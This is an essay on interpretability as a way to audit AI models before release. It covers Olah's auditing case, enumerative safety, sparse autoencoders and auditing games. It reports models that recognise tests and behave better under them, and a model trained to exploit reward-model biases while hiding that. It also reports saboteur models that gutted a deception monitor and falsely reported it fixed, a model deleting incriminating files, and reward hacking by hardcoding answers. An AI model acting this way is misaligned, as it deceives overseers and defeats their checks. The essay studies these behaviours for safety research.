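# Interpretability as auditing: the case for finding problems other safety methods miss

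## The argument for checking a model from the inside

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. One proposed use is auditing, in which researchers search an AI model's internal workings before its release for dangerous tendencies that tests of its behaviour have missed. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, has argued for this use since at least 2019.

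Checking a model from the inside is appealing because nobody writes a language model's rules by hand. Engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic training procedure changes them until the network's output scores well. When the finished model processes a text, each layer uses its weights to compute long lists of numbers, called activations. Engineers can print out every activation and still not know why the model gave its answer.

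Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that Olah pioneered, tries to reverse-engineer the network's parts. A feature is a property or concept that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. A circuit is a group of features, with the weights connecting them, that together carry out a computation. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a user asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature sets off a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" sets off "Austin". The user sees only the word "Austin", and can't tell from it whether the model worked through these steps or had memorised the answer to this one question.

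Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. Interpretability is one of several white-box methods. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) also lists further training that brings out dormant abilities, and attacks guided by gradients, which measure how a small change at one point in the network would shift the output. An argument for white-box access is therefore not automatically an argument for interpretability.

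### Olah's case in 2019

The earliest full statement of the auditing argument is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Hubinger warns that everything in it is his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah had named four ways interpretability could help, the most important being auditing.

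Hubinger says interpretability "gives you a mulligan", the free second shot that golfers sometimes allow each other. Before deployment, the developer inspects the model with every available tool. If it has learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, the developer discards the model and tries again. Ideally, the developer would run these checks throughout development to catch problems early.

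Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it classified images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at any misclassified images, since those would have revealed the answer. Olah hoped that tools that reliably caught planted faults would also catch real ones without having to "get lucky". Anthropic ran a version of the game on a language model in 2025.

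In Hubinger's account, the mulligan depends on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools. The expected benefit comes from finding more ordinary faults, where training has taught the model the wrong thing and nothing in the model works to hide it. Four years later, the deceptive model that Hubinger had set aside was the main case. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) compares a future audit to a "code review", and names as one of the most valuable possible results the ability to recognise a model that is "playing along" with even very hard tests.

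*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) is a weaker source for the argument than its reputation might suggest, because it mentions auditing only in passing, in a discussion of whether AI could do the interpreting. Olah's main hope for safety in the essay is more ambitious. He hopes that a complete list of a model's features might support claims about everything the model could do.

Taken together, these texts give an argument with four premises:

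1. Tests of behaviour only sample what a model can do.
2. A model can behave well for the wrong reasons.
3. The difference between good and bad reasons shows inside the model, in a form that people can read.
4. What the tools find is independent evidence, separate both from the training that shaped the model and from other safety methods.

There is good evidence that behavioural testing misses some problems. Most of the disagreement is about whether interpretability finds them, which is much less settled.

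### Tests only sample

Suppose a fault appears on one input in ten million, and a developer runs a million tests on randomly drawn inputs. The chance that at least one test finds the fault is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about thirty million tests. If the model answered a billion similar queries a day, the fault would appear about a hundred times daily.

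In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that if an event is much rarer than one in *n*, then *n* random samples will almost always contain no case of it, so they cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They then looked for better methods, using very small language models of one to four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would produce particular single tokens (words or pieces of words), which appeared on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and Wu and Hilton compared its estimates with the true rates, which they took from about 4.3 billion runs.

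One family of methods used gradients to search for inputs that produce the token, then corrected the estimate for the bias in that search. The other family used activations. Its main version split each recorded activation into two parts, assumed that the parts vary independently, and paired every first part with every second, which turns *n* samples into *n*² artificial ones. Both families did better than random sampling, and searching for inputs did better than the activation methods. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because a search fails when the triggering input is too hard to find.

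Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, attribute the method's tendency to overestimate rare events to its independence assumption. They propose an alternative that approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. The new estimator often does better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. The older one can do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor afraid of missing a catastrophe might well prefer it. But this work still deals with small models and single tokens, which is far from estimating how often a large model would deceive someone.

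Behavioural testing can also do better than the simple arithmetic suggests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the sampled answer was harmless. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can extrapolate the trend. Forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and it needs a trend to extrapolate. A fault triggered only by a secret phrase may leave no trace in queries without that phrase, so the premise that behavioural testing can miss problems still holds, most securely for faults with a narrow trigger.

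### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

More tests do little good if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Anthropic raises the same problem for a whole research programme. Training methods that work well should produce models that appear aligned on very hard tests, but that result would fit both the most hopeful scenario and one of the worst.

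Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI researchers use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside its task.

A model may behave differently when a task looks like a test without saying so in its written reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Montoya, Haskins and Adams built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Theirs used type hints, a harmless kind of annotation in Python code, more often when a task looked like a test. After the researchers suppressed every detected remark about being tested in their main model's reasoning, a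 7% gap in the use of type hints remained between test-like and ordinary tasks. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3%. The experiment shows that a difference in behavior can persist without the remarks that would reveal it. Because the researchers trained the habit in deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often training produces such a difference by accident, or how often the hidden reason is dangerous.

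### Whether the difference shows inside

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested is itself a sign of a test. Reading the model's activations avoids this problem because it doesn't require asking the question.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair is trained to rebuild activations accurately, which pushes the descriptions to carry information from the activations. When Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found descriptions suggesting a test in places where the model had written nothing to suggest one. These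 descriptions were more common on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less common after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

This pattern is encouraging, but it is not proof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have no ground truth to compare with, because nobody can observe what a model "believes" except through tools like this one. The tool's descriptions also contain invented details, such as a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and check their conclusions by other means.

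Simpler tools mislead in less obvious ways. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. Olah describes how a probe on an image model that recognises dogs' heads will find a "dog head detector" one layer too early, where the network has so far represented only snouts, fur and eyes. The probe scores well because those parts predict the head very well. Similarly, a probe for deception could pick up something that merely tends to accompany it. Black-box results do not have this problem, because a harmful output is observed directly, whereas a reading of the model's activations is an inference that has to be defended. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, notes that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice.

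It is also unclear whether the internals of stronger models will stay readable. According to Hubinger, Olah expected concepts to become crisper as models improved, up to roughly human level, and then to become crisp but alien. The evidence at the time came from image classifiers.

### Whether the evidence is independent

Machine-learning developers hold back part of their data as a test set. The model never trains on this data, so it cannot score well by memorising the answers. Amodei wants interpretability to play the same role for alignment, as a test uncontaminated by the training process.

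He names two ways developers can spoil the test. If they train a model directly towards reassuring readings, the readings are no longer independent, because training may change how the model represents its bad reasoning without removing that reasoning. If they check the readings too often during one production run and adjust the training each time, information about the test also leaks into the model, though more slowly.

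Discarding a model that fails an audit and training another is in tension with the rule against consulting the audit often, because each retry uses the audit's result. Suppose an audit catches 90% of flawed models and never rejects a sound one, and a developer retrains until a model passes. If half of all training runs produce sound models, the model that passes has about a 9% chance of being flawed. If only one run in a hundred does, the same audit leaves about a 91% chance. The value of retraining therefore depends on how often training produces sound models, even if no information about the audit has leaked and made it less reliable.

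The conflict was already present in 2019, when the four uses that Olah named also included giving a model feedback on its internal reasoning during training. Hubinger quotes an earlier article by Olah and co-authors warning that this "may lead to the model fooling us". In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a flat prohibition, calling training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". His rule is that developers may train on a model's output but never on the tools that reveal how the model produced it.

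The argument intensified in February 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire set out plans to do roughly what Mowshowitz had forbidden. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* concedes a tension with the test-set idea and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Quick tools would guide training, and slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. The essay also concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, and may therefore share blind spots. Goodfire cites its own work on false statements as evidence that the danger is manageable. In that work, a probe running on a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward during training, and it could still detect false statements in the trained model afterwards.

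Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the research on different grounds in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026). Nanda doubts that there is yet a working test set to protect. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector for models, and thinks Anthropic's use of interpretability in its release documents looks experimental. Critics replied in the comments that having a detector kept out of training is the whole point. If developers train against the internals and the bad signs vanish, the obvious possibility is that the model now hides them. One critic also expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

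By July the two sides had moved closer. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at the safety group Aether, accepts training on internals if some measures uncorrelated with the training signal remain for checking. This condition seems right but is hard to verify, because a tool kept out of training may still not work afterwards. The same review describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks by writing in the expected answers. General-purpose deception probes were almost perfect before the training but scored between 0.38 and 0.66 after it, where 0.5 is guessing, even though no one had trained against them. A new probe built from examples of the cheating still caught it every time, but building one requires knowing what to look for.

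Companies can also train against a held-out check by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two other models. Written reasoning is easier to train on by accident than activations are, but both kinds of check depend on the company's procedures to keep them separate from training.

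Olah doubts whether interpretability would be independent of other safety methods. Large models may contain too much for people to read, so AI systems may have to do the interpreting. Olah asks whether anyone should trust the AI that does the auditing, and suspects that many ways around this problem would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other approaches. Two checks that each miss one dangerous model in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if they fail on the same models. Olah would prefer people to do the analysis, or at least to verify the important parts. The tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard this is to achieve, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built both halves of it from copies of the model under examination.

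## Enumerative safety, or ruling out bad behaviour by listing every feature

An audit that finds no problems in a model doesn't show that the model has none. Olah's most ambitious hope for interpretability is that it could show this. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said that safety researchers most want to be able to say that "for all the situations the model could be in", it will never deliberately do something such as lie or manipulate people. He called the aim "wild and kind of crazy" and said that nobody was anywhere near achieving it.

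Olah returned to the aim three months later in *Interpretability Dreams* and explained why it fits poorly with ordinary machine learning. Researchers usually measure average performance over some distribution of inputs, whereas a "never" claim concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. The word "deliberately" makes the claim a little easier to establish, because honest mistakes don't count against it, but Olah concedes that it is very unclear how to define the word.

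### From all inputs to all features

Nobody can check such a claim one input at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of only 100 tokens. A model's features are far fewer, perhaps few enough to list. Olah therefore proposes replacing one "for all" claim with another:

- **Goal:** for every input, the model does not deliberately do X.
- **Route:** for every feature, the feature takes no part in any circuit through which the model would deliberately do X.

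Listing a model's features can rule out bad behaviour if the list is complete and if the features and their circuits account for everything the model computes. Researchers dispute both conditions.

The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, including Olah. It appealed to them partly because it might reveal "unknown unknowns". A complete list would include features that nobody had thought of, whereas a behavioural test or a probe finds only the kind of problem that somebody thought to look for.

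Elhage and colleagues suggest using the list to show that none of a model's "deceptive behaviour" features takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. The features might feed the circuits that summarise a spy novel, for instance, but not those that determine what the model tells a user about its own actions. In a footnote, they reject the simpler test of passing a model if the list contains no such feature, because a model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too. A model can't follow a spy novel or recognise a phishing email without some representation of deception, so if a capable model seemed to have no such feature, the most likely explanation would be a gap in the list.

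Anthropic has since found features of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024) reports features for deception, power seeking, unsafe code and dangerous information. The paper says that their existence alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits they belong to. It also says that the work has not shown any of the features to be useful for safety.

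Neel Nanda seems to have coined the label "enumerative safety". The earliest traceable use is in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which Nanda first posted in December 2022 and may have edited since. The entry describes understanding every feature in a model and checking them all for undesirable behaviour, such as deception. The label had reached research papers by September 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues called enumerative safety an "ambitious dream" in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and credited the idea to Elhage and colleagues.

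As the term "enumerative safety" spread, people who used it tended to leave out the footnote's warning. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes showing that a model is safe because all of its features are safe, or unsafe because at least one is harmful or not understood. A model that understands what a lie is would count as unsafe by that standard.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticised this version in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023). He argues that a feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun, and that the danger of single atoms is a poor guide to the danger of the molecules they form. Elhage and colleagues could accept both points, but Segerie also rejects the version based on circuits, partly because a system can deceive people even if no single part of it is dangerous. Some of the reasoning may happen outside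 the network, as when a model looks up a recipe and follows it. Segerie also quotes Hubinger's point that a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not contain any plan to do so, but might still seize power if it got the chance.

This last case is the hardest for enumerative safety. General circuits for pursuing goals and predicting people would produce the bad behaviour in certain circumstances, so there would be no separate scheming circuit to find. The auditor would still face the original problem of working out what those circuits do on every possible input.

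### Five features in two dimensions

Listing every feature is hard because neurons and features often don't match one to one. In image models, many neurons roughly stand for a single feature, but in language models a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features' directions are almost at right angles to one another, so they overlap slightly.

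To show that this can happen, they trained very small networks to compress a set of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the originals. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it kept only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

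Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activation points in that feature's direction. For directions of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. The table shows the readings for five features, A to E, where each active feature has a value of 1.

| Feature | Direction | Reading when only A is active | Reading when A and C are active |
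|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, the errors are easy to correct. The network sets negative readings to zero, and subtracting a small constant removes the false 0.31 on B and E. When A and C are both active, B has the strongest reading even though it is inactive. Such collisions do little harm if features are rarely active. If each of the five is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once only about 0.1% of the time.

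Under superposition, each neuron may represent a mixture of features, so an auditor can't check the model neuron by neuron. The auditor can't check every direction either, because even a two-dimensional space has infinitely many. Olah said the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would "rise or fall" on the question of superposition.

### Why a learned list can miss rare features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the packing. It converts each activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions in those proportions. In the standard form, training minimises

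‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and the fᵢ are the feature strengths. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody has to tell the SAE what the features are.

In the pentagon, most activations lie along five spokes, one for each feature. The sparsest way to rebuild them is to learn one direction per spoke. Suppose feature E never occurs in the SAE's training data. No activations lie along its spoke, so learning a direction for it would not reduce the training loss. If E later becomes active, the SAE can still rebuild the activation exactly by combining E's neighbours, A and D, each at 1.6 times E's strength. The auditor would then see two familiar features and no sign of a new one.

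Real features can be extremely rare. Olah noted that language models can identify him, although his name may come up only once in a hundred million tokens, or once in a billion. Such a feature would activate between one and ten times in a billion tokens of SAE training data, and learning it would barely improve the training score. A feature that responds only to a secret trigger phrase might never activate in that data. The auditor therefore still depends on a sample of inputs, which listing features was supposed to avoid, because the SAE learns its features from one. Olah raised this danger in the talk, describing a feature that activates very rarely and makes the model behave "totally differently".

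### How complete the lists are

In April 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model and that there might be a billion. If so, the list was about 3% complete. But the billion is a guess, and an auditor who doesn't know how many features exist can't tell when the list is finished. Reviewing a billion features at one minute each would also take one person more than 8,000 working years, not counting any study of the circuits that connect them.

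One way to estimate what a list of features misses is to measure how well a model reconstructed from those features performs, but this measure favours common cases. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher suggests that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits without changing its outputs very much, because the remaining 5% might handle most common tokens roughly right. Bushnaq also argues that the features a model uses in its thinking need not form a dictionary for its activations, which is what an SAE looks for. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions whether a model breaks down fully into features. If it doesn't, even a complete list of features would miss some of the computation.

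In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. This matters for enumerative safety because a network's designers set the number of neurons, so the list is complete from the start and researchers only have to describe each neuron correctly.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the boldest case in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which re-examined InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers had found the classic examples of tangled neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that the old tangles came mainly from design faults and weak tools rather than superposition, and that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of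 parameters.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model fires on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

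The number of neurons is still a difficulty. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse: only a few matter on any one token. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the sections their test model selected for each token, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so an auditor would have more to read for each token.

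Both tests also measure average error, so Bushnaq's warning applies. The neurons that the researchers switched off might matter a great deal on a few unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly objects that results like these depend on the prompts the researchers sampled, while the original worry was about behaviour in unexpected situations. Besides neurons, a language model has attention heads, which move information between words. As Nanda points out in the glossary, these have no equally natural units to list.

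The neuron results make a readable inventory of a large model look more achievable than it did in 2025, but they don't yet support a "for all" claim, which a single unexplained exception could invalidate.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objections

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the whole approach starts at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), they compare AI models to the weather and the mind. Meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. In such systems, huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that no single part contains. Hendrycks and Hiscott also say it is only an assumption that a model's reasoning consists of steps people could grasp.

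Olah's main reply to the problem of scale is that features are organised. They often come in families that vary along some dimension, such as detectors for curves at different angles. Language models have neurons for "token X in language Y", a family with two variables. Someone who understands the pattern needn't study every member from scratch, much as a person can understand a large database without reading every entry. Olah also expects many features to recur across models, a hypothesis called universality, so work on one model would make the next easier to understand. If that isn't enough, AI systems could do much of the interpretation, though he worries about trusting them.

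Olah doesn't want to stay at the level of single features either. He notes that mathematicians seldom work directly from axioms but can trace a claim back to them when they need to. He wants features and circuits to be that kind of foundation for larger-scale theories. His disagreement with Hendrycks and Hiscott is therefore partly about which level researchers should study first.

These are reasonable grounds for hoping that a large number of features won't make the approach unworkable. But the evidence was limited when Olah wrote, and most of it came from image models, because superposition made similar structure hard to find in language models. Automation doesn't solve the problem of missing features, since an AI can't describe a feature that isn't on its list. Olah acknowledged that the automated methods he knew of would still require a solution to superposition.

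Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that explanations have to be short to be useful, and that short explanations leave out the cases that matter. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and the two reason that nobody would have needed such a large model if a paragraph could capture what it does. Much of the model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and the risk is often in these edge cases.

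This argument applies only partly to enumerative safety, because an auditor needs the answer to a narrow question, such as whether any deception feature feeds a particular circuit, rather than a paragraph that explains the whole model. A computer could search a very long list of features for that answer. But the problem returns with Olah's feature families, because a rule that summarises a family may fit 999 of its members and be wrong about the thousandth.

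Olah comes closest to answering the objection about edge cases with an analogy from physics. The ideal gas law works until the gas condenses, and a finer-grained theory should predict where the law will fail. His main example from neural networks is the induction head, a small circuit that continues repeated sequences. When it forms during training, it produces a visible bump in the model's error curve. But researchers could already see that bump. Predicting a dangerous exception that nobody has seen is much harder, and Olah offers no example of it. The objection therefore still stands, and it is the most serious one for enumerative safety because it concerns the same rare features that an SAE is likely to miss.

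The essay's case from interpretability's track record is also strong. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months analysing one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite SAEs, because DeepMind had just made them a lower priority.

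Their claim that no finding has stood the test of time is too strong. In his 2023 talk, Olah described researchers who understood the curve detectors in an image model well enough to rewrite the whole circuit by hand. If Cammarata is right, flawed architectures and weak tools also explain some of the later failures. But that would mean much of the field spent years building SAEs to untangle networks that were not badly tangled, so its record would look little better. Olah himself said the ambitious programme had "a significant chance of not working".

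Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more effort into top-down methods, especially representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that correlate with a property such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress them. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that a model's organisation matters more than its individual parts.

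Olah objects to starting from the top because a researcher with a plausible hypothesis will easily find something that correlates with it, as with the probe that detected dogs' heads too early. A top-down search also begins with a property somebody has already named, so it loses the protection against unknown unknowns that made a complete list attractive. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that loss because they think developers can make models safer without a mechanistic account of them. They may well be right, but making a model more honest doesn't establish that it will never lie.

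## Auditing games and audits before release

An audit can be useful if it finds problems that other methods miss, even if it doesn't prove that a model will never lie. Researchers can test whether an audit finds such problems with an auditing game, like the one Olah's team played with image classifiers. Anthropic played one with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025).

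### Four teams and a hidden objective

The planted problem involved the reward model, a second model that scores a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, giving high scores to some things people don't want. One group of researchers, the red team, trained a language model on synthetic documents describing about fifty such biases. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish. The red team then trained the language model to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

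Four other teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of them found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of models with planted flaws. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead emphasizes that success "relied heavily" on samples of the model's training data, and that the team without access to the data failed.

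The two accounts are compatible, but the second makes the game weaker evidence for interpretability. The model had learned about the biases from documents in plain English, so a team that could search the training data might find the explanation written there. The original researchers had also trained the SAE on the planted documents, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). An SAE trained without them might not have revealed anything clear about reward models. A company could also train an SAE on its own model's data, but in a real audit nobody would know in advance which documents mattered. Four teams are also too few to show how much the SAE contributed.

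In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described how Anthropic set the same challenge for an AI agent, which could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent also uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, it used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model's answers. This is probably the safest way to use interpretability in an audit, because a misleading reading only wastes some time. But it works only if the auditor can get the model to show the flaw during a test.

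### The replication on an open model

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the game's model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, so that other researchers could try their own methods on it. They used the same documents and trained the model to exploit all but five of the biases. The model came to exploit those five more often as well, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to seek reward rather than separate habits.

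Black-box questioning failed to reveal this objective. An AI interrogator held 100 conversations with the model at each stage of training. After the last stage, the model almost never mentioned the biases, even when the interrogator already knew what they were. The researchers also tried indirect methods, having the model write the user's side of a conversation or complete a sentence about an assistant that was behaving strangely. Marks and colleagues had used these methods to get information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively, but on Llama both rates were close to zero.

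However, the model exploited the biases as often as before, and one published transcript includes the remark that July has "31.0 days". A careful tester could have collected such oddities without access to the model's internals, but the questioning did not reveal their common cause.

The researchers then looked for that cause with an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without the planted documents. They summed each feature's activation at the marker that opens the model's turn, across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the twenty features with the highest totals. One of these fired when the model recommended films, urged users to vote, put a country's population in brackets or used needless decimal places. It also fired on the planted documents, both where they described the biases and where they mentioned the Oxford study that had supposedly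 discovered them. A single feature therefore linked behaviours with no obvious connection. The result also partly answers the worry about the original SAE's head start, since Goodfire's SAE had no such advantage.

But an auditor who looked up the feature's usual meaning could easily have dismissed it. In the original Llama model, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they had planted when they examined the twenty features. They did not run the game with teams, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team.

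### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic's next auditing game tested the audit it runs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign models. They wanted to know whether the audit would catch a model that made no special effort to evade it.

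An automated agent tested all five models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. An auditor tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

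Some of the evidence was blatant. In one test, a user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that scanned model outputs for signs of deception and self-preservation. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

Without Bowman, the automated agent would have identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It had flagged the other two models' sabotage in individual transcripts almost every time, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged its scores and wrote an overall summary, because even the benign models behaved erratically enough to obscure it. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An audit based on activations would have to solve the same problem, because it also produces thousands of readings that someone has to sift through.

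The game did not test the case for interpretability. The audit was behavioural, and the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so their actions revealed the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues list the harder cases that remain: models that conceal their aims, models that recognise an audit and behave well until it is over, and models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. Advocates of interpretability expect it to be most useful in the first two cases.

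### What white-box audits found in real models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each model it releases. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) describes an early attempt to audit a leading model through its internals. The investigation began because the model remarked more and more often during training that a scenario looked like a test, and models that make such remarks rarely go on to misbehave. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests without mentioning it, and how it would behave if it didn't recognise them.

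The researchers used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, the features whose activity had increased most between the two versions included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. The researchers then suppressed features like these, one at a time, in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of the scenarios, and in more than 80 it wrote that it was being tested. Suppressing some of the features made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour.

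In one of these scenarios, the model could delete files that incriminated it. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from treating the situation as a test, it deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so, although Anthropic concedes that the steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. Suppressing this recognition raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but made no difference in scenarios about financial crime. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering.

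Behavioural testing had revealed the recognition, and the white-box work estimated how much it mattered. The audit mainly exposed a weakness in the tests, which made the model look somewhat better than it was. This is less dramatic than catching a scheming model, but useful because a developer relies on those tests for most of what it knows about a model. Anthropic found no growth in features for deception or secrecy, and described these experiments as "far from airtight".

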